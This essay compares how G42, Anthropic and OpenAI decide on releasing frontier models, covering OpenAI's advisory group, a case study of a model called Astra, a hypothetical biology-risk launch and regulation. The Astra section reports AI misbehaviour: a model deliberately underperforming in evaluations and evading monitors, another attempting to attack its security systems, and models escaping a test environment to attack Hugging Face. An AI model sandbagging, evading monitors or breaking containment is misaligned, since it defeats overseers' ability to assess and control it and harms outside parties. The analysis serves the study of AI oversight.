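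The SAG is supposed to consider all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. Even a model with low scores is cleared only if the SAG concludes that it is below the threshold, whereas G42's presumption can clear a weaker model without anyone making a finding. OpenAI has its own shortcut for models that staff have adapted from one already found to be below High. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly.

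The SAG also considers what other companies have released. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The company doesn't specify who would approve the change, but it would presumably be Altman, on the SAG's advice. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the new version of the framework had divided experts. Under the previous version, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

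### What the group can settle itself

| Decision | The SAG's part | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Approve threat models, which describe routes to severe harm and set thresholds | Reviews and approves | The SAG |
| Decide whether the framework covers a model, in doubtful cases | Makes the "final determination" | The SAG |
| Find that a model is High or Critical | Makes the finding | Unclear |
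| Judge the safeguards sufficient | Assesses and recommends | Chief executive or designate |
| Approve the release | Recommends | Chief executive or designate, unless the directors reverse it |
| Change the framework | Reviews and recommends | Chief executive or designate |

The SAG's power over threat models is valuable because the SAG uses it before any particular launch is at stake. But Altman has the final say over changes to the framework, which also contains the thresholds, so he could presumably rewrite a threshold that the SAG had approved.

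It is less clear whether he can overrule a finding that a model is High or Critical. Under the procedure, the SAG "determines" this, but the appendix on decision-making gives the company's leadership "all final decisions". This may not matter much in practice, since he could accept the finding and still approve the release.

The SAG cannot delay a launch by taking its time either. OpenAI's leadership can act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This makes sense in an emergency, such as when a released model is helping hackers and must be withdrawn quickly. But the rule also applies outside emergencies, and to decisions that don't make things safer. If the SAG asked for a three-week deep dive, Altman could release the model before it was finished.

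The framework also has a fast track for urgent risks. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report quickly, and the chair should coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate response. The fast track speeds up the SAG's advice, but it doesn't let the SAG stop anything by itself.

### The directors' committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined it in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's remit covers all of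 OpenAI, including the company that sells its products.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, while the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Directors outside management can therefore stop a release. G42's February framework does not provide for this.

The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require anyone to tell it that Altman has rejected the SAG's advice, or to wait for the committee's view before a launch, so the committee might reverse his decision only after the model is released. A reversal then would still help if the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, but it could not undo an attack that had already happened.

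The committee also needs staff, because without them its few directors would have to rely on management for most of their information. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) in November that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's role, particularly if the committee could hire staff. He added that the company's commitments might turn out to be just "words on paper".

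The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the company's models in the European Union, also oversee severe risks there. OpenAI presents important changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which suggests that neither has to approve them. The SAG is one of several bodies and officers that can propose such changes, and the legal department runs the process.

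### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's procedure had its hardest known test in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

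By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

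A threshold determination should work as this one did. OpenAI questioned the test after a perfect score, ran a better one, and then had experts check the result on realistic targets.

OpenAI also had substantial evidence on safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and separate filters and monitors added protection. In tests designed to induce a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It judged these protections sufficient and released Astra on 3 September.

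OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI had found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, but a model that can hide its abilities could undermine the tests on which a Capabilities Report depends.

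Under the framework, the SAG should have made the Critical finding and advised on the release, and Altman or his designate should have accepted the remaining risk. But OpenAI's announcements of 7 and 18 August and 1 and 3 September don't mention the SAG and attribute every judgement to "we". Outsiders cannot tell from them whether the group recommended the release, asked for tighter restrictions or was divided. The framework also calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcements give the 91.5% refusal rate without one. Someone decided that rate was high enough, presumably in light of the other layers of protection.

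### Did OpenAI follow its rule on Critical models?

There is no public evidence that Altman released Astra against the SAG's advice. It is more doubtful whether OpenAI followed the framework's rule to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

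OpenAI did slow down. It had already paused some training for two weeks after an incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After the warning of 7 August, it stopped work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. But some training and testing of Astra continued, and the large run resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical.

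OpenAI has a plausible defence, because the duty to halt lasts only until the company specifies suitable standards. By late August it had set stricter rules for isolating models from the internet, protecting their weights and monitoring what they do. On 1 September it also said safeguards for a Critical model had to stop attackers from misusing the model and quickly contain it if it acted without permission. These aims are reasonable, but they are broad enough that two competent reviewers could disagree about whether Astra met them.

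The apparent lack of the expected update is harder to justify. OpenAI does not appear to have revised the framework before releasing Astra, so it applied its new standard without first adding it to the framework, where it was supposed to be. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, which is weaker than a promise, and the test results had gone from doubt to a Critical finding in under four weeks. But an early update would have gone through the SAG and let outsiders compare Astra with a fixed standard.

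eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded its old framework as obsolete. The company's own wording was milder: it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Part of the problem is that the SAG's two reports are mainly about deployment, while the Hugging Face attack happened during testing.

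Other OpenAI staff can stop work at that stage. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These teams can stop a dangerous test faster than the SAG could meet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and it is not clear whether approving the documents will be the SAG's job.

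### When the advice is no

Suppose the SAG finds that the safeguards on OpenAI's next model are too weak for a general release and recommends limiting it to vetted customers, but Altman disagrees. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework also lets Altman accept "any residual risks". He could therefore decide that the risk was small enough and approve the general release, probably without breaking any rule.

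Overruling the SAG would, however, leave a written record. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendation unless the information is too sensitive. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the company must also write down why a model's risks are acceptable. An executive who overruled the SAG would therefore have to justify the decision, and colleagues could compare that justification with the SAG's advice. This is the best feature of the design, because a single committee that both assessed the danger and approved the launch could adjust its assessment to fit the launch without anyone noticing.

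Leaving the decision with the chief executive also has advantages. He can weigh considerations that a safety group might neglect, such as the value of a powerful model to people defending hospitals or banks from hackers. The directors can also hold him responsible more easily than anyone else. And advisers may be franker if they don't have to answer for a lost launch.

OpenAI undercuts that last advantage by asking the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Looking for the least disruptive way to reduce a risk is sensible up to a point. But if Altman is going to weigh the disruption from a delay anyway, the SAG should not have to soften its advice to avoid that disruption.

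The public would learn much less than employees about a disagreement between the SAG and Altman. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, but not what the SAG recommended or whether Altman followed it. Adding a line with both facts to each system card (OpenAI's version of a model card) would fix this without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### The staff who supply the evidence

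The quality of the SAG's work depends on the reports it receives, and the teams likely to write them were reorganised in July 2026. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The merger could bring safety staff closer to the models while they are still in training, but it could also mean that the people testing a model answer to someone whose main job is to build it.

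In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts OpenAI's reply that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks. The SAG may therefore be one of the few places at OpenAI where anyone considers all of a model's dangers together.

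The most serious complaint came in October from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press and argued that their contacts with outside experts had been within their jobs and the company's norms. They feared that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The letter gives only their side and does not allege that OpenAI released a model in breach of its procedure. But if they are right about the effect on colleagues, the dismissals would directly weaken the SAG, because its reports would leave out concerns that staff were afraid to write down.

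Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a reason to abandon its plans for outside assessors, and OpenAI went ahead with the plans. On 16 November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The SAG could already seek independent opinions on the evidence it receives, but was not required to.

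## The same model under all three companies' rules

Suppose a company has trained a new chatbot model, and its biology tests cannot rule out that the model would seriously help a novice who wanted a biological weapon. A trial with volunteers would probably settle the question, but it would take six weeks, and the product team wants to launch in two. The company has filters that should block dangerous questions, but nobody has tested them against a determined user.

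The case is hypothetical, but G42, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published rules that would apply to it. At G42, the answer also depends on whether staff follow the February 2025 framework or use the October 2025 committees.

### Has the model crossed the threshold?

The three companies' thresholds differ slightly. G42's covers a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon. According to the passages that METR quotes, an OpenAI model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A model can therefore reach that level even if rival chatbots already offer the same help. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered models that could help someone both create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but not spread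 it might therefore have crossed the other two thresholds but not Anthropic's.

Under G42's February framework, inconclusive tests lead to an in-depth evaluation, unless the model benefits from the presumption in favour of weaker models. G42 doesn't name anyone to make the finding. The Governance Board reviews risk assessments, and outside experts advise if G42 thinks it appropriate, but the published clauses include no veto or appeal. They also don't forbid a launch during the evaluation, so the product team could argue that it needn't delay the launch for the six-week trial. The October arrangement helps only a little, because the frontier committee assesses the risks of frontier uses but G42 doesn't ask it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

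After colleagues and usually outsiders have commented on a risk assessment, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept it. Either can withhold approval, and there is no appeal if they agree. When Anthropic faced similar evidence about Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections as a precaution.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would make the finding itself, and could take independent expert advice first. It could also ask for the volunteer trial. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule its finding, but the directors can reverse management's decisions.

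### Are the filters good enough?

The untested filters should worry all three companies. OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach. Without tests of the filters, they would have little to put in their report to the SAG. The SAG would judge the evidence and make a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The directors could again reverse that decision.

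Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4. The chief executive and the RSO would have to agree that the new model's filters met that standard. They would have the same advisers and the same power to refuse as before.

Under G42's February framework, the model would probably need Deployment Mitigation Level 2, which aims to stop even determined users from reliably obtaining weapons advice. But G42's web summary lists monitoring, prompt filtering and anomaly detection at level 2, and mentions red-teaming only at level 3. A product manager could confirm that the level 2 measures were in place without knowing whether they achieved the aim. The Governance Board reviews safety protocols, but G42 doesn't name anyone whose job is to reject the argument that having the measures is enough. It has published no veto or appeal process.

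G42's October rules are better here. They require both automated and manual red-teaming, and the "relevant review committee" must ensure that staff have adequately reduced the risks. The RAI Team works with the product team on how to reduce them. The committee could refuse to approve the filters until someone had red-teamed them, and G42 describes no way to appeal a refusal.

### Launch day

Two weeks pass and the trial is still running. At each company, one of the people responsible for safety thinks the launch should wait.

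At G42 in February 2025, the person objecting to the release might be the Head of Technology Risk. He could object on the Governance Board, but no published clause requires the board's consent before a launch. The board could take the matter to the Executive Leadership Committee if he showed that someone had broken the framework, but not if he had only a general worry about the model. G42 has not named anyone who approves a release, so he might first have to find out whom to persuade.

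Under the October arrangement, the frontier committee could withhold its sign-off, which should stop the launch. The RAI Review Committee might be able to do the same. The RAI Team also signs off, though perhaps only on starting a project. The product team has no stated right of appeal, but its business leader could try asking for an exemption under G42's general procedure for business risks. All this assumes that someone had classified the model as frontier.

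Anthropic's RSO approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which should include this one. If the RSO refused, the launch would be delayed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also veto the launch, but only if the case for it relied heavily on the dangers that competitors' models already posed. Anthropic has not published a way to appeal against the RSO's decision, although the chief executive might be able to replace him.

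At OpenAI, the SAG could recommend waiting for the trial. The chief executive could launch anyway, but he would leave a written record that he had rejected the advice. The directors could reverse his decision, perhaps after the first customers had used the model.

### Stopping work and moving the threshold

Holding back the launch would not protect the model from theft, so somebody might also want to stop its development. Under G42's February framework, work "must be paused" if the company cannot reach the necessary security level, but G42 doesn't say who orders the pause. The Governance Board can advise and escalate a breach. In October, G42 gave the Review Committee the power to halt projects in extreme cases, but did not mention an appeal process.

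Anthropic's RSO also approves relevant development decisions, so he could refuse to let the next stage begin. OpenAI's rule on halting development applies to models at the Critical level, and this model would probably be rated High. The chief executive could still stop the work if the SAG advised it, or the directors could order him to.

The product team might instead propose a new threshold that covers only models that can help with both making and deploying a weapon. At G42, the Governance Board would have to propose the change and the Executive Leadership Committee would have to approve it, though the RAI Executive Council may have taken over that approval in October. OpenAI's chief executive could adopt the change on the SAG's advice, but the directors could reverse the decision. Only Anthropic requires its directors to approve such a change beforehand. Its chief executive and RSO would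 have to propose the change, and the directors would hear the Trust's views before deciding. Neither Anthropic nor G42 provides for an appeal.

The table puts the person or body that decides first, followed by any adviser.

| Question | G42, February 2025 | G42, October 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it crossed the threshold? | Nobody named; Governance Board reviews | Nobody named; frontier committee assesses risks | Chief executive and RSO; staff and outsiders comment | SAG; outside experts may advise |
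| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Nobody named; Governance Board reviews | Relevant review committee; RAI Team helps | Chief executive and RSO; staff and outsiders comment | Chief executive or designate; SAG recommends |
| May it launch? | Nobody named; no adviser named | Probably the frontier committee; others also review | RSO must approve; no separate adviser named | Chief executive or designate; SAG recommends |
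| Should work stop? | Nobody named; Governance Board can escalate | Review Committee, in extreme cases | RSO can refuse approval; no separate adviser named | Chief executive or designate; SAG recommends |
| May the rules change? | Executive Leadership Committee; Governance Board proposes | Same committee or the RAI Executive Council | Directors; Trust gives its views | Chief executive or designate; SAG recommends |
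| Who has a veto over the launch? | Nobody named | Frontier committee and perhaps two other bodies | RSO; the Trust in one situation | Directors can reverse the decision |
| Where can the losing side appeal? | Text silent; breaches go to the Executive Leadership Committee | Text silent | Text silent; staff can report breaches | Text silent; directors can step in |

None of the companies' own rules expressly requires the launch to wait for the six-week trial, so someone has to insist on it. Anthropic's RSO and G42's frontier committee could require the delay on their own authority, while OpenAI's SAG would need the chief executive or the directors to agree.

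### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI would give a company more reason to delay the launch. Companies that sign it promise to complete a full assessment of severe risks before putting a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they find those risks acceptable. A signatory could hardly claim to have finished the assessment while still waiting for the most important result.

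Measure 8.1 of the Code is also useful for assessing the three companies' governance. It separates responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership (managing the risks), support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories should divide these responsibilities among the levels of the company in a way that suits its size and structure. Assurance must go to the directors in their supervisory role or to another suitable independent body.

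OpenAI fits this scheme best. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees, the chief executive owns the decision, and the SAG supports and monitors. Outside experts can provide assurance, though the SAG doesn't have to consult them.

At Anthropic, the directors and the Trust oversee, and outside reviewers provide some of the assurance. The RSO's place is less clear, because the RSO helps make the decision and also supervises how the company carries out its policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the 2025 version of the policy whether the RSO was part of the "first line", which makes decisions, or the "second line", which advises and challenges those who do.

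G42's February framework assigns oversight to a body made up of managers. It does not name risk owners or give the directors a role. The external audits could provide assurance, but the published clauses do not require the auditors to report to the directors. By October, G42 had divided the work more clearly. Business owners define AI systems, the RAI Team monitors risks, and the RAI Executive Council reports to the G42 Board on at least some matters. G42 could satisfy much of Measure 8.1 by naming the owner of each risk and sending the audit results to its directors.

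The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. G42 does not appear to have signed it, so Measure 8.1 does not bind the group. The Act could still apply to G42 if it put a model with "systemic risk" on the European market, because the law also covers providers based elsewhere. Publicly releasing the weights of a very capable Jais model might meet that condition.

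### What California makes developers publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and makes sure staff follow the rules. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

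If Anthropic or OpenAI launched the hypothetical model, the public should therefore learn that the biology tests were inconclusive. It might not learn that the RSO had hesitated or that the SAG had advised against the launch. SB 53 requires companies to describe their governance, but none of the clauses METR quotes requires them to name the person who approved a particular release. The law also doesn't require a committee with a veto, so OpenAI can leave the final decision to its chief executive.

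Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives it a reason to write vague rules. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the law applied to G42's February framework, a regulator could perhaps show that G42 had failed to restrict a deployment. The regulator would have more difficulty showing that the wrong person had approved one, because G42 never named who should approve deployments.

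California's SB 53 applies to Anthropic and OpenAI but probably not currently to G42. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. G42 may well have the revenue, but it does not appear to have announced a model trained with that much computation. G42's framework therefore remains a voluntary promise under California law.

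### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The companies were Google, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Anthropic and OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). G42 did not sign. Amodei signed for Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI.

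Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including their biological and cyber risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

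The directors' committee must also ensure that the company deals with any problems, according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In the hypothetical case, the committee could reasonably demand that staff test the filters before the launch. But the accord does not expressly give the committee or the auditor a veto over releases, and an auditor might not look at the filters until months later.

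OpenAI already had a suitable directors' committee. Anthropic may have had more to do, because its scaling policy assigns safety duties to the whole board and to the Trust. G42 had already promised internal and external audits, which are similar to the two middle layers, so it would mainly need a directors' committee. Adding one would also fix one of the biggest weaknesses in its February framework.

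The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but until then a company that ignored the accord would risk only its reputation.

### How outsiders score the three companies

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed outside comparison that includes G42. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher first scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%.

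G42 does better on governance alone, scoring 38% in the main results to OpenAI's 35%. The figures in an appendix differ slightly, partly because it gives G42 more credit for its internal audits and incident-handling procedures, but G42 still leads OpenAI by three points. The appendix breaks the totals down as follows, except that the audit figures here are averages of its two audit criteria.

| Part of the governance score | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 |
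|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 35% | 48% | 25% |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 38% | 70% |
| Oversight from outside management | 20% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 15% | 47% |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 53% | 72% |
| Total | 100% | 49% | 39% | 42% |

G42's lead over OpenAI depends on how the study weights different kinds of safety oversight. A management risk committee can add up to 6.25 points to a company's governance score, while an executive risk officer and an advisory committee can each add up to about 3.3. G42 gained 5.6 points from its Governance Board, Anthropic 2.5 from its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI 3 from its Safety Advisory Group. If all three had carried the same weight, G42 and OpenAI would have been roughly level.

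This weighting may be justified, since committees of this kind are common in other risky industries. But SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had helped with G42's framework, and three of them also co-wrote the risk management guide they took their criteria from. It would not be surprising if the framework contained the features SaferAI looks for. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

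The scores are also a poor guide to what would happen at launch. They measure whether a company has described a process, not whether the process is good. They cover G42's February framework rather than its October committees, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy rather than the current one. G42 would probably score higher now on some criteria, while Anthropic might score lower because it gave up its fixed limits.

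A rating by an organisation with no part in G42's framework would help, but the best-known one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), does not include G42 among its nine companies, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas, including governance, and OpenAI first on risk assessment. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, and no company earned more than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses information from the companies as well as public data.

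### A committee, an officer or an advisory group

The officers on a committee notice different things, and four of them should be harder to pressure than one.

How much this helps depends on how the committee votes. Suppose the launch is a mistake, and each of four officers independently has a 50% chance of realising it. If one objection is enough to stop the launch, the committee stops it 94% of the time. If it takes two objections, the figure falls to 69%. If it takes three, it falls to 31%, which is worse than leaving the decision to one officer. G42 has not published a voting rule for either its Governance Board or its frontier committee. Its officers also share an employer and read the same test reports, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the committee would stop the launch 50% of the time under any of these rules, the same as one officer would.

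A named officer can act faster than a committee. If someone starts using a released model to help make a weapon on a Saturday night, the officer can order the model withdrawn while a committee is still arranging a call. The public also knows whom to blame, because an officer who personally approved the hypothetical launch could not later claim that a colleague was supposed to have checked the filters.

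The drawback is that so much depends on one person. The officer may know a lot about machine learning and little about pathogens, or may be a friend of the chief executive. Good advisers can partly make up for gaps in the officer's knowledge, but a conflict of interest is harder to solve if the chief executive also chooses the officer.

An advisory group separates judging how dangerous a model is from deciding whether to sell it. Its members can say that the biology results are alarming without having to decide whether they justify a delay. The chief executive has to answer for that decision, and he can make it quickly because he doesn't need the group's consent. But he is likely to be under more commercial pressure than anyone else in the company. If he has promised investors a launch this month, expert advice may only change how he explains his decision.

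Speed matters more after a launch than before one. If a committee takes three extra weeks to approve a model, the company loses some sales and users may get the benefits later, but people could die if the committee takes three weeks to withdraw a dangerous model. It therefore makes sense to require several people's approval for a release, but to let any one of them suspend a model already in use.

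None of the three designs is independent, because everyone involved works for the company. Independence has to come from directors outside management, a body such as Anthropic's Trust, or auditors who can publish what they find. These outsiders are slower and usually know less about the model. They don't need to review every release, but they should hear about a serious disagreement before the launch. In the hypothetical case, a rule sending any written objection to the directors at least three working days before release would still leave the product team most of its two weeks.
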